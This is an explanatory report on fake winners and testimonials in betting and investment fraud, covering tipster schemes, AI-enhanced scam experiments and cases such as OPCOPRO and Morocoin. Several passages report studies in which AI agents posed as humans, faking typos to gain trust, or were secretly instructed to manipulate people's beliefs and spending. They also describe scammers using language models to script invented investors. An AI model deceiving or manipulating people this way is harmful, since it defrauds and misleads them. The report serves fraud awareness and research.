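# Generative AI and Fabricated Social Proof in Gambling and Investment Marketing

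## How fake winners sell bets and investments

Fabricated social proof is evidence a seller invents to show that other people have succeeded, such as a happy customer who never existed, a winning slip for a bet nobody placed, or a trading profit from a demo account. Sellers of bets and investments relied on it long before generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, gave them a new way to make it.

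Social proof is evidence that other people have chosen or profited from something, which makes it look like a safe choice. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised the term in his 1984 book *Influence*. Copying others is often sensible, since they may know something the newcomer does not. It is less reliable when the others were also copying, because a large crowd can then rest on a few early guesses, and it is no guide at all when the seller has invented the crowd.

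### Why other people's winnings persuade

A bettor who buys a tip finds out whether it won, but not whether the tipster is any good. American bettors typically risk $110 to win $100, so they must win 110 of every 210 bets, or 52.38%, to break even. The difference in win rate between a bad tipster and a superb one is small. Sports Illustrated's *1-900-RIPOFFS* (1991), an investigation of telephone tipping services, gave 57.7% as the best record that one independent checker had documented in four years, at a time when the services routinely advertised 75% to 90%. Someone who picks winners by tossing a coin will get 55 or more right out of 100 about 18% of the time. A record of 100 tips therefore cannot reliably separate skill from luck, and few customers wait to see that many.

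A trading scheme can be even harder to judge, because the seller often controls the account and the buyer sees only a number on a screen. The buyer cannot test the product, so they look for people who have already tried it.

A representative sample of bettors would make poor advertising. Tupikova (2026), in *Bank of America*, reported that the bank's customers got back about 75 cents for every dollar they paid into betting apps, and that the ratio never reached break-even in seven months of data. Some of the difference may have remained in betting accounts, but the customers as a group still put in considerably more than they took out. A seller who wants to show winners therefore has to select them or make them up.

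Fake winners also help the seller deal with an awkward question: why would anyone with a profitable secret sell it? British police describe the usual answer in Report Fraud's *Betting fraud*. The supposed insider says that bookmakers know his face and will no longer take his bets. The excuse is weak, but people are less likely to question it when they see a row of satisfied customers.

### Older ways to invent a record

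The simplest trick is to leave out the losses. Stu Feiner, who owned several American tipping services, let Sports Illustrated track his picks for four weeks in September 1991. He won 19 and lost 32. During the same period he sent out a brochure that gave his "documented" record for the year as 9-3. He explained that 9-3 was his record for the first weekend, before the magazine started counting. The figure may have been true, but it was worthless because he had chosen where to stop.

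Companies called "monitors" checked tipsters' records for the public, but the magazine found that many belonged to the tipsters they monitored. Ed Horowitz, who sold tips as the Professor, said that two monitors had offered to take his picks on Friday for about $250, or on Monday, after the weekend's games, for $1,250. A $4 review booklet called the *Football Betting Guide* denounced nearly every tipping service as a fraud and then recommended ten, of which the top two belonged to people connected with the booklet.

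These methods are still in use. In an article for AARP, an American organisation for older people, *Online Sports Betting Can Be a Gamble as Scams Flourish*, a Colorado casino's marketing director describes sellers who build up "inflated reviews and fake statistics" and then sell the same bet to hundreds of people, with different outcomes for different buyers.

Tipsters can build a reputation for picking winners without faking a record by giving different customers opposite tips. In 1991, tipsters called the crude form of this "double-siding". One service urged some of its customers to back Pitt against Notre Dame and others to back Notre Dame. When a tipster repeats this over several matches, some customers may receive only winning tips and conclude that the tipster can predict results.

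Suppose a seller has 1,024 addresses and picks matches that can't end in a draw. Before the first match, he tells 512 people that the home team will win and the other 512 that the away team will. He then drops everyone who got the wrong tip and splits the rest in half again for the next match. The group halves each time, so after five matches 32 people have seen five correct tips in a row. The seller has sent 1,984 messages and needs to know nothing about sport. Five more rounds would leave one person who had seen ten correct tips in a row.

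Each of the 32 remaining recipients can work out that a guesser gets five predictions in a row right only once in 32 attempts, about 3% of the time, and may conclude that the seller is not guessing. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion would follow only if there had been one attempt, and there were 1,024. The 992 people who could correct the mistake no longer hear from the seller and don't know that the 32 exist.

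The same method works with any number of outcomes, so long as the seller starts with enough names. RealClearMarkets' *Pundits, Coin Tosses & Typing Monkeys* (2011) describes a stockbroker who sends opposite newsletters about one volatile share to a mailing list of 10,000 and after four months has 625 astonished prospects. The British illusionist Derren Brown used six-horse races for *The System*, a 2008 Channel 4 programme. He began with 7,776 people, enough to cover every combination of winners in five races. *Derren Brown* (Walker, 2008) recounts that the groups shrank to 1,296, 216, 36, 6 and finally one, a single mother. For a sixth race, on which Brown's tip was no better than a one-in-six guess, she put up £3,000 of her own and £1,000 borrowed from her father. One televised case cannot show how many people would go so far, but it does show how convincing a streak can be to someone who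 has checked every result herself.

For a seller of tips the scheme has a useful by-product. The 32 survivors will give testimonials, and they will mean every word.

### How tipsters and affiliates earn

A tipster publishes or sells betting predictions. Some charge a subscription, and many also work as affiliates, paid by gambling or trading firms for the customers they send. *Tipsters and Addiction in Spain*, a 2021 study of how young people see gambling influencers, lists both sources of income alongside the tipster's own betting.

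When a follower clicks the link under a tip and opens an account, the bookmaker uses a code in the link to identify which affiliate to pay. *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (Hing, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024), a study for Australia's governments, describes the main payment arrangements. Under "cost per lead", the affiliate gets a fee when the customer registers, and under "cost per acquisition", when the customer first deposits money. The most common arrangement is a revenue share, in which the affiliate typically receives 25% to 40% of everything the customer ever loses with that firm. Such rates are unusually high for marketing. *Role of affiliate services in promoting illegal online gambling in Australia* (2022), by ACMA, the country's communications regulator, compares a gambling affiliate's 30% with market averages of 1% or 2%.

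In *The social media tipsters who win when you lose* (2016), the BBC found that some British tipsters received about 30% of their followers' losses, or £30 on a losing £100 bet. They earned this share on every bet placed through the follower's betting account, including bets unrelated to their tips. When a follower won, the bookmaker deducted money from the tipster's balance, and later losses had to make up the deduction before the tipster earned again. A reviewer of tipsters estimated that about half of those online had such a deal, and many did not mention it on their accounts.

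A 19-year-old tipster with more than 70,000 followers told the BBC that he had seen other tipsters encourage followers to roll their winnings from £25 up towards £1,000, then deliberately lose the last bet. He had a 30% deal himself and said that he would not risk his reputation that way. His accusation is hearsay, but affiliates can profit without giving bad advice on purpose. Ordinary bettors lose on average whatever advice they get, so an affiliate on a revenue share only needs to bring in customers and keep them betting. An affiliate who earns a fee per deposit needs to persuade each customer only once. Under either contract, a picture of a stranger's winnings is at least as effective as a sound tip and takes less work.

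Hing and colleagues found that 37.7% of 1,015 Australians who bet online at least once a fortnight used free betting information services, which include tipsters, influencers and comparison sites. They also found that 10.8% used tipsters who charge. The researchers considered the free services almost certain to have a commercial tie to the bookmakers they promote, whether or not they disclose it.

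### Ping, zing and sting

Tipsters usually want a customer who keeps betting, while organised scammers want a money transfer and follow a more deliberate sequence to get it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes accounts of the criminal groups it bans from its products, and its *Scam operations* (2025) divides their work into three stages. In the "ping", scammers first contact a stranger. In the "zing", they stir emotion, whether excitement about a profit or panic about a loss. In the "sting", they take money or valuable information.

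A ping, the scammer's first contact with a target, can be an advertisement, a text message to thousands of numbers or something more personal. The 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an investment scam whose operators looked for American men in their forties in the medical professions and approached them by replying to their posts about golf.

Fake winners appear in the "zing" stage of a scam, when the target has replied and is wondering whether the offer is real. One Cambodian operation that OpenAI banned sent text messages inviting Americans to WhatsApp groups with names similar to that of a real investment firm. An OpenAI investigator received one of the messages and followed it up. Anyone who joined soon saw half a dozen accounts discussing investment, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying confidence and experience. The scammers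 had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. Including doubters was shrewd, because a newcomer with doubts could watch someone else get over them.

Scammers can also make the target a winner. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a "task scam", probably Cambodian, that offered people implausibly high pay for liking social media posts. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, the operators built trust with fake testimonials and small real payouts before demanding entrance fees or cryptocurrency. Like the five correct tips the 32 received, the payouts give victims evidence they have checked for themselves.

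OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian border city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance and gambling scams at the same time. It says members used ChatGPT to invent investment experts and to create a fake cryptocurrency trading screen and images of stock-purchase confirmations and gambling platforms. Some posed as online casino staff and told people that they had won but had to make a deposit or pay an activation fee before they could collect the reward.

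### What generative AI could change

Nothing in that sequence requires AI, and OpenAI says that most of the scams it disrupted in 2025 fitted AI into existing methods, mainly to save labour. Its sample is partial because it sees only what people do with its own products. Scammers once needed a writer for a testimonial and an actor for a video testimonial, but can now produce either for almost nothing. Moneysmart, the Australian financial regulator's consumer site, warns in *An AI investment scam journey* that scammers can quickly fill search results with invented reviews, news articles and websites, so a cautious buyer who looks up a firm finds more fabrications. (The regulator removed over 19,400 online scams in the 2025/26 financial year, up 182%, but that total covers online scams of every sort and does not isolate the effect of AI.) A crew in Cambodia can now write fluent English or Spanish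 without hiring anyone who speaks it. A suspicious customer can use an image search to trace a stolen photograph to its real owner, but this doesn't work on a generated face. Generated faces also make it easy to give an invented tipster a portrait. An experiment in Ontario has tested whether all this makes people part with more money.

### Theft, unlicensed gambling and deceptive marketing

The people who use fake winners run three quite different businesses, and the customer's money meets a different fate in each.

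Some schemes are outright theft, with no real bet or investment. Cory Zeidman, a professional poker player, pleaded guilty in December 2024 to conspiracy to commit mail and wire fraud. He and his partners had charged bettors for supposed inside information on sporting events, which was made up or came from internet searches. AARP reports that prosecutors put the takings at more than $25 million between 2004 and 2020. Scamwatch, an Australian government service, uses the word "scambling" for fake online slot machines and casino games. Players may win a few times early on, and then the operators suspend their accounts and demand invented taxes or fees.

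Unlicensed gambling is harder to classify. The games may be real and the operator may pay its winners, but it has no licence to serve customers in their country, so they lack the protections a licence brings. Online slot machines and casino games are illegal in Australia whoever runs them. Some offshore sites treat their customers fairly and others steal from them, and it is very hard to tell them apart from outside.

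In deceptive marketing by real firms, the product is lawful but the story is false. In 2017 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), Britain's advertising regulator, ruled against the licensed casino 888 over a page that looked like a news article. It described William, who was depressed and more than £130,000 in debt from his wife's cancer treatment when he staked £10 and won over 30 times his annual salary in one spin. The page showed his overdrawn bank statement, and "readers" reported their own winnings in the comments. An affiliate had made the page. 888 said this broke the terms of their agreement and dropped the affiliate, but the ASA held 888 responsible because it stood to benefit. The ASA based its ruling on social responsibility and disguised advertising, so it did not have to decide whether William existed, but it found the same story in an advertisement for Ladbrokes, a rival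 that could not identify the affiliate behind it. Another ASA case involved a page for Sky Bingo about a McDonald's employee from Aberdeen who had won £296,121 on her lunch break. All of these advertisements appeared more than five years before ChatGPT.

Affiliates blur the boundaries between the three businesses because they can send customers to a licensed bookmaker one day and an illegal site the next. Responsible Affiliates in Gambling, a British trade body, told a parliamentary committee that rogue affiliates advertise sites aimed at people registered with Gamstop, the national scheme that lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed websites. It added that an advertisement can follow every rule of the advertising code and still lead to an unlicensed operator.

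## The Ontario experiment on AI-enhanced investment scams

In 2024 the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's financial markets regulator, gave 2,010 Canadian adults an imaginary $10,000 each to invest through a simulated social media feed. The feed showed six investments, three of which were scams. Some participants saw ordinary scams, and others saw versions that the researchers had improved with cheap or free AI tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), which the commission produced with a consultancy called the Behavioural Insights Team, reports that participants put 22% more into the AI versions than others put into the ordinary ones.

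### What the participants saw

Every participant saw the same three genuine offers, which the researchers modelled on real ones: an exchange-traded fund (a basket of investments that trades like a share), a robo-adviser (software that manages a portfolio) and a popular cryptocurrency. Each had a fraudulent counterpart. The three conventional scam posts promised guaranteed or unrealistic returns and contained mistakes in grammar or formatting.

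For the AI feed, the researchers changed each scam in a different way. They used a text generator to correct the fund post and make it more persuasive. They replaced the robo-adviser post with one for a trading algorithm supposedly driven by AI, so that AI became part of the product. They also used a video generator to make a polished clip of a "respected industry expert" recommending the cryptocurrency.

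Participants had to invest the full $10,000. The researchers told them beforehand that part of their pay would depend on how their choices performed over 12 simulated months. The median participant took five and a half minutes.

Participants were randomly assigned to see conventional scams, AI-enhanced versions of them, or the AI-enhanced versions with one of two protections. The first protection, which the researchers called "inoculation", was a post from a trusted source, such as a regulator, that people saw before the scams. It showed an example of a scam and pointed out the warning signs. The second was a simulated browser plug-in that labelled suspicious posts as medium risk (yellow) or high risk (red).

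| What the group saw | People | Average put into scams | Average value after 12 simulated months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 | $6,485 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 | $5,373 |
| AI-enhanced scams after a warning post | 511 | $4,771 | $6,014 |
| AI-enhanced scams with browser labels | 489 | $3,682 | $7,266 |

People shown the AI-enhanced scams put $967 more into them than people shown the conventional scams, a 22% increase. (One line of the study's report misprints this as 2%.) The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the spread of the answers implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly $640 to $1,290. Someone who split the money evenly without reading the offers would have put $5,000 into scams. The group shown conventional scams invested less than that in them, while the group shown the AI versions invested slightly more.

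Financial knowledge seems to have helped less against the AI versions. People who answered all three knowledge questions correctly put $3,930 into conventional scams and $5,379 into AI-enhanced ones, a rise of 37%. Among those who got none right, the rise was 13%. The Commission considered its subgroups too small for detailed analysis, so this difference may not be reliable. One possible explanation is that knowledgeable readers had been relying on bad grammar to spot scams.

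### How well the countermeasures worked

The warning post cut investment in the AI-enhanced scams by 10%, reversing a little over half of the increase that the AI versions had produced. The browser labels cut it by 31%, to less than people invested in conventional scams without either measure.

Both results come from favourable conditions. Participants saw the warning moments before they chose. In an American study cited by the Commission, warning videos reduced willingness to invest in frauds by 44% at first, but the effect faded over six months. The plug-in caught every scam because the researchers already knew which posts were scams. They also had it put a yellow label on one genuine offer. Participants invested about as little under yellow labels as under red ones ($2,333 against $2,406), and the Commission tentatively suggests that people respond more to the presence of a label than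 to its colour. A real plug-in that mislabelled honest firms would therefore lose them customers. It would also miss some scams, and earlier research on fake news suggests that people find unlabelled posts more believable when other posts nearby carry warnings.

### What the 22% can support

Participants invested imaginary money and could not refuse to invest. The Commission thinks the effect of AI could be larger in real life, where people have more to lose and scammers can use deepfakes, which it considered inappropriate to test. The effect could also be smaller, because people with real savings at stake can look up the firm, ask a relative or leave the money in the bank, and any of these might stop a polished scam as easily as a clumsy one. The comparison between groups is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts because the rules were the same for every group.

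A bigger difficulty is that the AI versions were compared with conventional posts containing errors that any competent copywriter would have fixed. The 22% therefore compares good presentation with bad, and does not show that AI writes a better scam than a skilled person does. The distinction hardly matters for a criminal who cannot write good English and will not pay someone who can.

The experiment also provides little evidence about fake winners in particular. The researchers changed the wording of one post, the product in another and the medium of a third, but reported only the combined increase, so the video's contribution is unknown. The Commission calls that video a testimonial, but its speaker is an expert who recommends the investment, which makes it an endorsement. None of the AI changes the Commission describes added a satisfied customer or a picture of someone's profits. To isolate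 the effect of a fake customer, researchers would have to keep the offer and wording the same and vary only whether a customer vouched for it and whether a person or an AI model had invented that customer.

### Whether AI wins more trust than a human scammer

Many investment scams depend on weeks of friendly conversation, whereas a social media post has to work in seconds. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studied "romance-baiting", in which a scammer befriends the target and later introduces a fake investment platform. The researchers asked 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners and let them believe both were human. One was an AI agent built on the commercial language models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. To pass as a person, it broke its messages into short bursts, added typing mistakes and waited a few minutes before replying.

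On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten people (46%) installed it for the AI partner, compared with about four (18%) for the human partner. Volunteers also gave the AI partner higher overall trust scores and sent it most of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener".

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted with participants as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers, with months of practice and often under threat of violence, would probably do better. The human also recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app, so some of the gap may reflect which kind of app people wanted. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending someone your savings. Still, the result shows that an AI agent could keep up a false identity for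 a week with people who did not expect to be talking to an AI, and that they liked its company.

Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to steer them towards one view. A comparison group instead read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then tested whether people would act on their opinions, including by committing money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, though its success varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it persuaded, so the number of such tactics in a scammer's script is a poor guide to how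 much money the script will bring in.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) gives a reason not to treat trust as a proxy for spending. Some of its 572 participants served as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won, either on their own or after talking with ChatGPT or another person. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. Neither the AI nor the human advisers were trying to scam anyone, and participants knew whether they were talking to a machine, so the result does not contradict the DeepMind studies, but it does weaken any argument that infers large losses directly from high trust scores.

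There is less evidence on invented reviews. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could distinguish AI-written product reviews from real ones, but people who fail to recognise a fake review won't necessarily buy because of it. *First Impressions* (2026) tested how genuine reviews and AI summaries of them affect people's intention to buy. None of these experiments showed people a stranger's winning bet slip and then measured how much they staked. Whether a fake win makes people bet more, and by how much, can still only be inferred from the general psychology of social proof.

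### How much real loss can be traced to AI

The most detailed official figures come from the United States, where victims of online crime can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 72,984 complaints about investment fraud, with losses of $8.65 billion. Of these, 4,356 complaints (6%), with losses of $632 million (7%), carry the label "AI Related". The FBI did not record the label in earlier years, so these figures cannot show a trend.

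The label means only that the complaint contains a reference to AI. AARP described the $893 million in losses under this label, across all types of crime, as "tied to AI-related scams", which is more than the definition supports. The Ontario posts show how the label can include scams whose advertisements were written without AI and miss scams that used it. A victim of the fake trading algorithm would mention AI even if a person had written the whole advertisement, while a victim of the fund post would have no reason to mention it, although AI had rewritten the text. The FBI believes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved.

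Interviews with scammers support that belief. Gressel and colleagues spoke to 145 people who had worked in or around Southeast Asian scam compounds. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate messages, polish them and draft replies. The interviews also show that much of the work did not need AI. One trafficking victim had heard that a copy of a fraudulent investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200. Senior staff still handled the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, and insiders said that forced labour remained cheaper than full automation.

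Average losses are higher in investment complaints that mention AI, at about $145,000 compared with $117,000 for the rest. This 24% difference is probably close to the 22% in the Ontario experiment only by coincidence. People who lose more may investigate more thoroughly and write longer complaints, and schemes that advertise AI may target different people than other schemes do.

Estimates that start from the type of fraud can be much larger. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many Americans lose money to investment scams that use deepfakes. As a stand-in, they used the FBI's figures for cryptocurrency investment fraud, because the FBI associates this kind of fraud with AI-generated media. In 2025 the FBI recorded about 62,000 complaints and $7.28 billion in losses (it gives $7.23 billion elsewhere).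 Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, so the researchers multiplied the complaints by 20 to get about 1.24 million victims.

That estimate is nearly 300 times the number of investment complaints that mention AI, and both figures come from the same forms. It counts every cryptocurrency investment fraud as a deepfake scam. It also applies an old reporting rate for consumer fraud in general to victims who may have lost their savings and have more reason to complain. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved deepfakes. Their separate count from a database of news reports ranged from 23 to 970,166 cases for 2025. They rated their confidence as low and classified the trend as "Unclassifiable".

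They also wanted to know whether each scam attempt was becoming more harmful or there were just more attempts. Answering that requires a count of all attempts, including failures, which hardly anyone reports. Their best guess was that attempts are growing faster than losses, so the average attempt now does less damage. This is compatible with the Ontario result, because AI could make an advertisement more persuasive while also making it so cheap that scammers show it to far more people who would never have fallen for it.

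Even a complete record of which scams used AI would not show how much of the loss AI caused, because some victims would have paid anyway. In the Ontario experiment, the AI group put $5,328 into scams, and the conventional group's behaviour suggests that about $4,361 would have gone to scams without AI. AI therefore accounts for about 18% of the money that people put into AI-enhanced scams. Applying that share to the FBI figures would be a mistake, because every participant in Ontario saw the same number of scams, while a real scammer can use AI to reach people who would otherwise have seen none.

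Victims can report on a complaint form whether they noticed AI, but they cannot know whether the same scam would have reached them without it, or how they would have responded. Scammers' financial records would be better evidence if investigators could compare an office's takings per worker before and after its staff began using AI.

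## OPCOPRO, a chat group of invented investors

In October 2025, people began receiving text messages inviting them to join a WhatsApp group for investors. Check Point, an Israeli cybersecurity company, traced where the invitations led and published its findings in January 2026. It concluded that scammers had invented the group's two experts, its other members and all their profits, and had used AI for much of the work. A fictitious firm called OPCOPRO eventually took the victims' money. People who joined the group spent weeks among strangers who seemed to be getting rich, whereas participants in the Ontario experiment looked at fake offers for a few minutes.

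### From a text message to a deposit

The text appeared to come from a well-known financial firm and promoted a "skyrocketing stock" with returns of more than 70%. The firm confirmed to Check Point that it had nothing to do with the message. Other victims came through Google advertisements or Telegram, another messaging app. In each case, the scammers quickly moved people into a private chat, where no outsider could contradict them.

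The chat that Check Point studied most closely was in fluent Hebrew. Two supposed professionals ran it, posting market forecasts, summaries of the day's trades and reports they attributed to well-known banks. Check Point could find neither of them on LinkedIn, in professional databases or in public records, and judged their portraits to be AI-generated. The group's roughly 90 members asked helpful questions, reported profits, thanked the experts and never disagreed.

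Some members also wrote to victims privately to answer questions, describe their own gains and encourage them to take part. A cautious person surrounded by praise may well want a second opinion from someone with no stake in the scheme. These members seemed to offer one, but the people who ran the group were behind their messages too.

The scammers also used public records and web pages to make OPCOPRO look legitimate. The experts claimed a partnership with Oppenheimer Holdings, a real American investment bank. They pointed to filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, and to a registration as a "money services business", the category for firms that transfer or exchange money. Companies supply the information in such records themselves, and the records do not authorise them to sell investments. Five websites registered between August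 and December 2025 repeated the claims, as did press releases on sites that publish them without checking the contents. One release described a joint trading programme between "OPCO" and "GS", initials that a reader could take for Oppenheimer and Goldman Sachs. Anyone who searched for the firm would have found several pages that agreed with one another but came from the same source.

After some weeks the experts offered selected members a trading platform that supposedly used AI and could return 370% to 700% within a few months. To use it, members installed an app called O-PCOPRO from Google Play or Apple's App Store. Google had removed the app by the time Check Point published, but Apple had not. The SEC's investor alert *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* warns that a listing in a well-known app store does not make an app or the trading inside it legitimate.

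Members then had to submit their full legal name, identity number and a photograph of their identity document through the app. Real brokers run similar checks, so the request probably made the firm look more respectable. The scammers could also sell the documents or use them to impersonate the victim. Finally, the member sent a deposit by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency, and the app showed a growing balance.

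Check Point gives no number of victims and no total for their losses. The OECD's *AI-Powered 'Truman Show Scam' Creates Synthetic Realities for Fraud* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary that mentions "significant financial losses", but it rests on Check Point's findings and adds no figure. (Check Point took the nickname from the 1998 film about a man who does not know that his whole life is a television programme.)

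### An app that showed whatever the server sent

The app had no trading logic, did not process market data and could not manage a portfolio. It was little more than a "WebView", a component that displays a web page inside an app. Each time a member opened the app, it fetched its contents from a single server that the scammers controlled. They could show any balance, chart or trade they chose, such as a $5,000 balance on a $1,000 deposit.

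This design also helps to explain how the app got into the official stores. Reviewers look for harmful code, and the app had none. Check Point found none of the usual behaviour of malware when it examined the app, and recognised the danger only after connecting it to the chat groups, the websites and the press releases. The scammers could also change what the server sent at any time, including after a review. The app worked like a win screenshot that they could keep updating, and victims took it for their own account.

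### What exposed the group

Most of the evidence against the group came from comparing its claims with records outside the chat:

- The members' phone numbers were unreachable and belonged to internet phone services. Caller-identification databases linked them to unrelated names.
- The members' profile pictures appeared nowhere else online. One private person might leave no trace, but 90 keen investors would not.
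- The experts reported trades only after the market had closed and never sent an alert in time for anyone to follow it.
- One table included a trade in VTRS, the ticker of the drug company Viatris, at a price that the share never reached on the day claimed.

The VTRS trade is the strongest evidence because checking it requires no judgement about anyone's tone or face. Stock exchanges record each share's highest and lowest price every day, and a trade outside that range did not happen. A scammer could easily avoid this mistake by waiting until the market closes, picking a share that rose, and copying two real prices from its chart. The resulting table would pass the same check but would still be no evidence of trading skill, because the share was chosen after it rose.

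Check Point also treats the lack of any disagreement as a warning sign. This sign would not have helped in the Cambodian groups that OpenAI investigated, where the scammers also wrote messages from invented investors who had doubts.

### How much of it AI did

Check Point calls the operation "fully synthetic" and "AI-powered" in its summary but is more careful in its detailed account. There it says many members "appeared" to be automated or under central control, and it writes "we assess" before its claim that the scammers used language models to produce personas and conversations. Security researchers use "assess" for conclusions they infer from evidence rather than observe directly. Check Point saw the operation's messages but reports no access to the software or people that produced them.

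Its case for AI rests on signs that have other possible explanations.

| What Check Point saw | How it explains the sign | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew messages with stray Arabic or English words | A language model mixed up its languages | Someone ran a script through a translation program |
| Instant, polished messages without slang or typing errors | Software wrote and sent them | Staff pasted in prepared text |
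| Trades that contradict market data | A language model made up figures that nobody checked | A person made up figures that nobody checked |
| Repetitive websites and a generic app with unused permissions | AI helped to build them | The scammers reused a template |
| Portraits with unnatural lighting and no history online | An image generator made them | Someone edited photographs that had never been online |

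The claim about the portraits is the best supported, since a stolen photograph would normally have left a trace. The scammers probably also used a language model for some of the text, as the scam workers in Gressel and colleagues' recent interviews routinely did. Check Point makes the larger claim that software ran the conversation, with automated characters adapting to each victim in real time. The signs in the table could also have come from a small staff with a good script and a translation tool.

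Check Point argues that running such a group by hand would take a large, disciplined workforce. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia already have one, and their forced labour is cheap. A group chat also takes less work than it appears to, because one script serves everybody watching and the scammers can reuse it for the next group. Automation would save the most labour in private conversations, where each victim needs their own replies. Check Point says that bots conducted the private chats, but offers no evidence specific to those chats.

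Check Point sells Harmony Mobile, a phone security product, and recommends it in the same report, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. That is no reason to doubt the findings that other people can check, and Check Point published the app's digital fingerprints, the web addresses and the cryptocurrency wallets so that they could. However, the claim that makes the scam sound new is the hardest for an outsider to verify.

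Other accounts dropped the qualifications. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud* describes both the experts and the members as AI-generated. In 6abc's *"Truman Show Scam" bilking unsuspecting victims out of money*, an American television report, Check Point's Dave Meister calls the whole chat "completely A.I.-generated" and says that there are "no real people in there". The evidence shows that the members were invented, but Check Point's written report does not establish whether a program or a person typed their messages.

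### The conversation translated in one block

OpenAI had better evidence about the Cambodian chat groups it exposed in October 2025, because it could see both the messages its investigator received and what the scammers had asked ChatGPT to do. The scammers had translated the investors' discussion in one block, so the supposed conversation was a single script.

The documented use of AI in that conversation is therefore translation. OpenAI also found that the same operation used its models to write the text messages that invited people in, but it does not explain how the scammers composed the Chinese original. If OPCOPRO worked similarly, translating messages in blocks could explain the uniform tone and perhaps the stray foreign words. There is no evidence that it did, but given the comparison, a crew with a script is at least as plausible as 90 independent bots.

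Staff at another Cambodian operation had ChatGPT write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and of employees at fake trading firms, then write social media messages in those characters' voices. When a target replied, they often pasted the reply into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the conversation in character. OpenAI also banned a scam centre, very probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places, which suggests that it still had a large human staff.

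Some of the scammers told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. When WhatsApp banned the investment groups, the operators sent messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. After a ban, members who already trust the expert may follow him to a new group if his excuse is good enough.

### The clubs that fed Morocoin

On 22 December 2025 the SEC sued three supposed cryptocurrency platforms, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor, and four "investment clubs" that sent them customers. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) alleges that the clubs were WhatsApp groups and that the scheme took at least $14 million from Americans between January 2024 and January 2025.

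Each club had a "professor", who commented on the economy and the markets, and an "assistant", who dealt with members daily. Both sent trading tips and attributed them to AI-generated "signals". Members posted screenshots of successful trades and praised the signals. The SEC says at least some of the screenshots "appear" to have come from people in the scheme. The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* goes further, describing "fictitious members" sharing manipulated images.

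The SEC's more cautious wording allows for the possibility that some screenshots came from real members. A member who followed a tip and then saw a profit on the platform had good reason to tell the group. That member would have been sincere, like the 32 people who had received five correct tips in a row, and newcomers could not have told the sincere posts from the planted ones.

The platforms showed live crypto prices next to invented account balances. Once members had settled in, the professors promoted new digital tokens from three companies that did not exist. The companies were supposedly connecting brains to computers (NeuralNet), building a satellite network (SatCommTech) and making humanoid robots (HumanBlock). One professor said his AI program valued SatCommTech at $20 billion. An investor thought he had put $1 million into its token and that his stake had grown to about $28 million.

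Members could also take out loans to buy more tokens, with the club as guarantor. The loans were only figures added to members' accounts, but the platforms later demanded that members repay them with money from outside the platform before withdrawing anything. One woman handed $18,900 in cash to a courier, wired another $97,000 and "borrowed" $800,000. She thought she had made more than $25 million.

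Members had joined because others were winning. When they hesitated to repay their loans, the clubs appealed to their loyalty to one another. Lane Wealth's assistant said the club would go bankrupt unless everyone paid. AI Wealth's professor called repayment "a battle to protect the reputation and value of the Wealth Club itself", and Zenith's professor warned that unpaid loans could lower the token's price.

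The platforms used the SEC's name in their last demand, announcing that the regulator was investigating them and would freeze all accounts for about three years. They gave members ten days to withdraw their money and offered to speed this up for a fee. Some members paid, but none of them got anything back.

The SEC traced $7.4 million in cryptocurrency from 57 investors and $6.6 million in ordinary money from 26. Some people may be in both counts, so the SEC identified between 57 and 83 victims, who lost an average of $169,000 to $246,000 each.

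The SEC alleges only one real use of generative AI, which was to make deepfake videos of prominent financial professionals for some of the advertisements that drew people into the clubs. Otherwise, AI was part of the sales pitch, and the software said to produce the "signals" did not exist. The complaint does not allege that AI wrote the professors' messages or made the screenshots. That does not rule it out, because the SEC only had to allege that the statements were false, not who or what wrote them.

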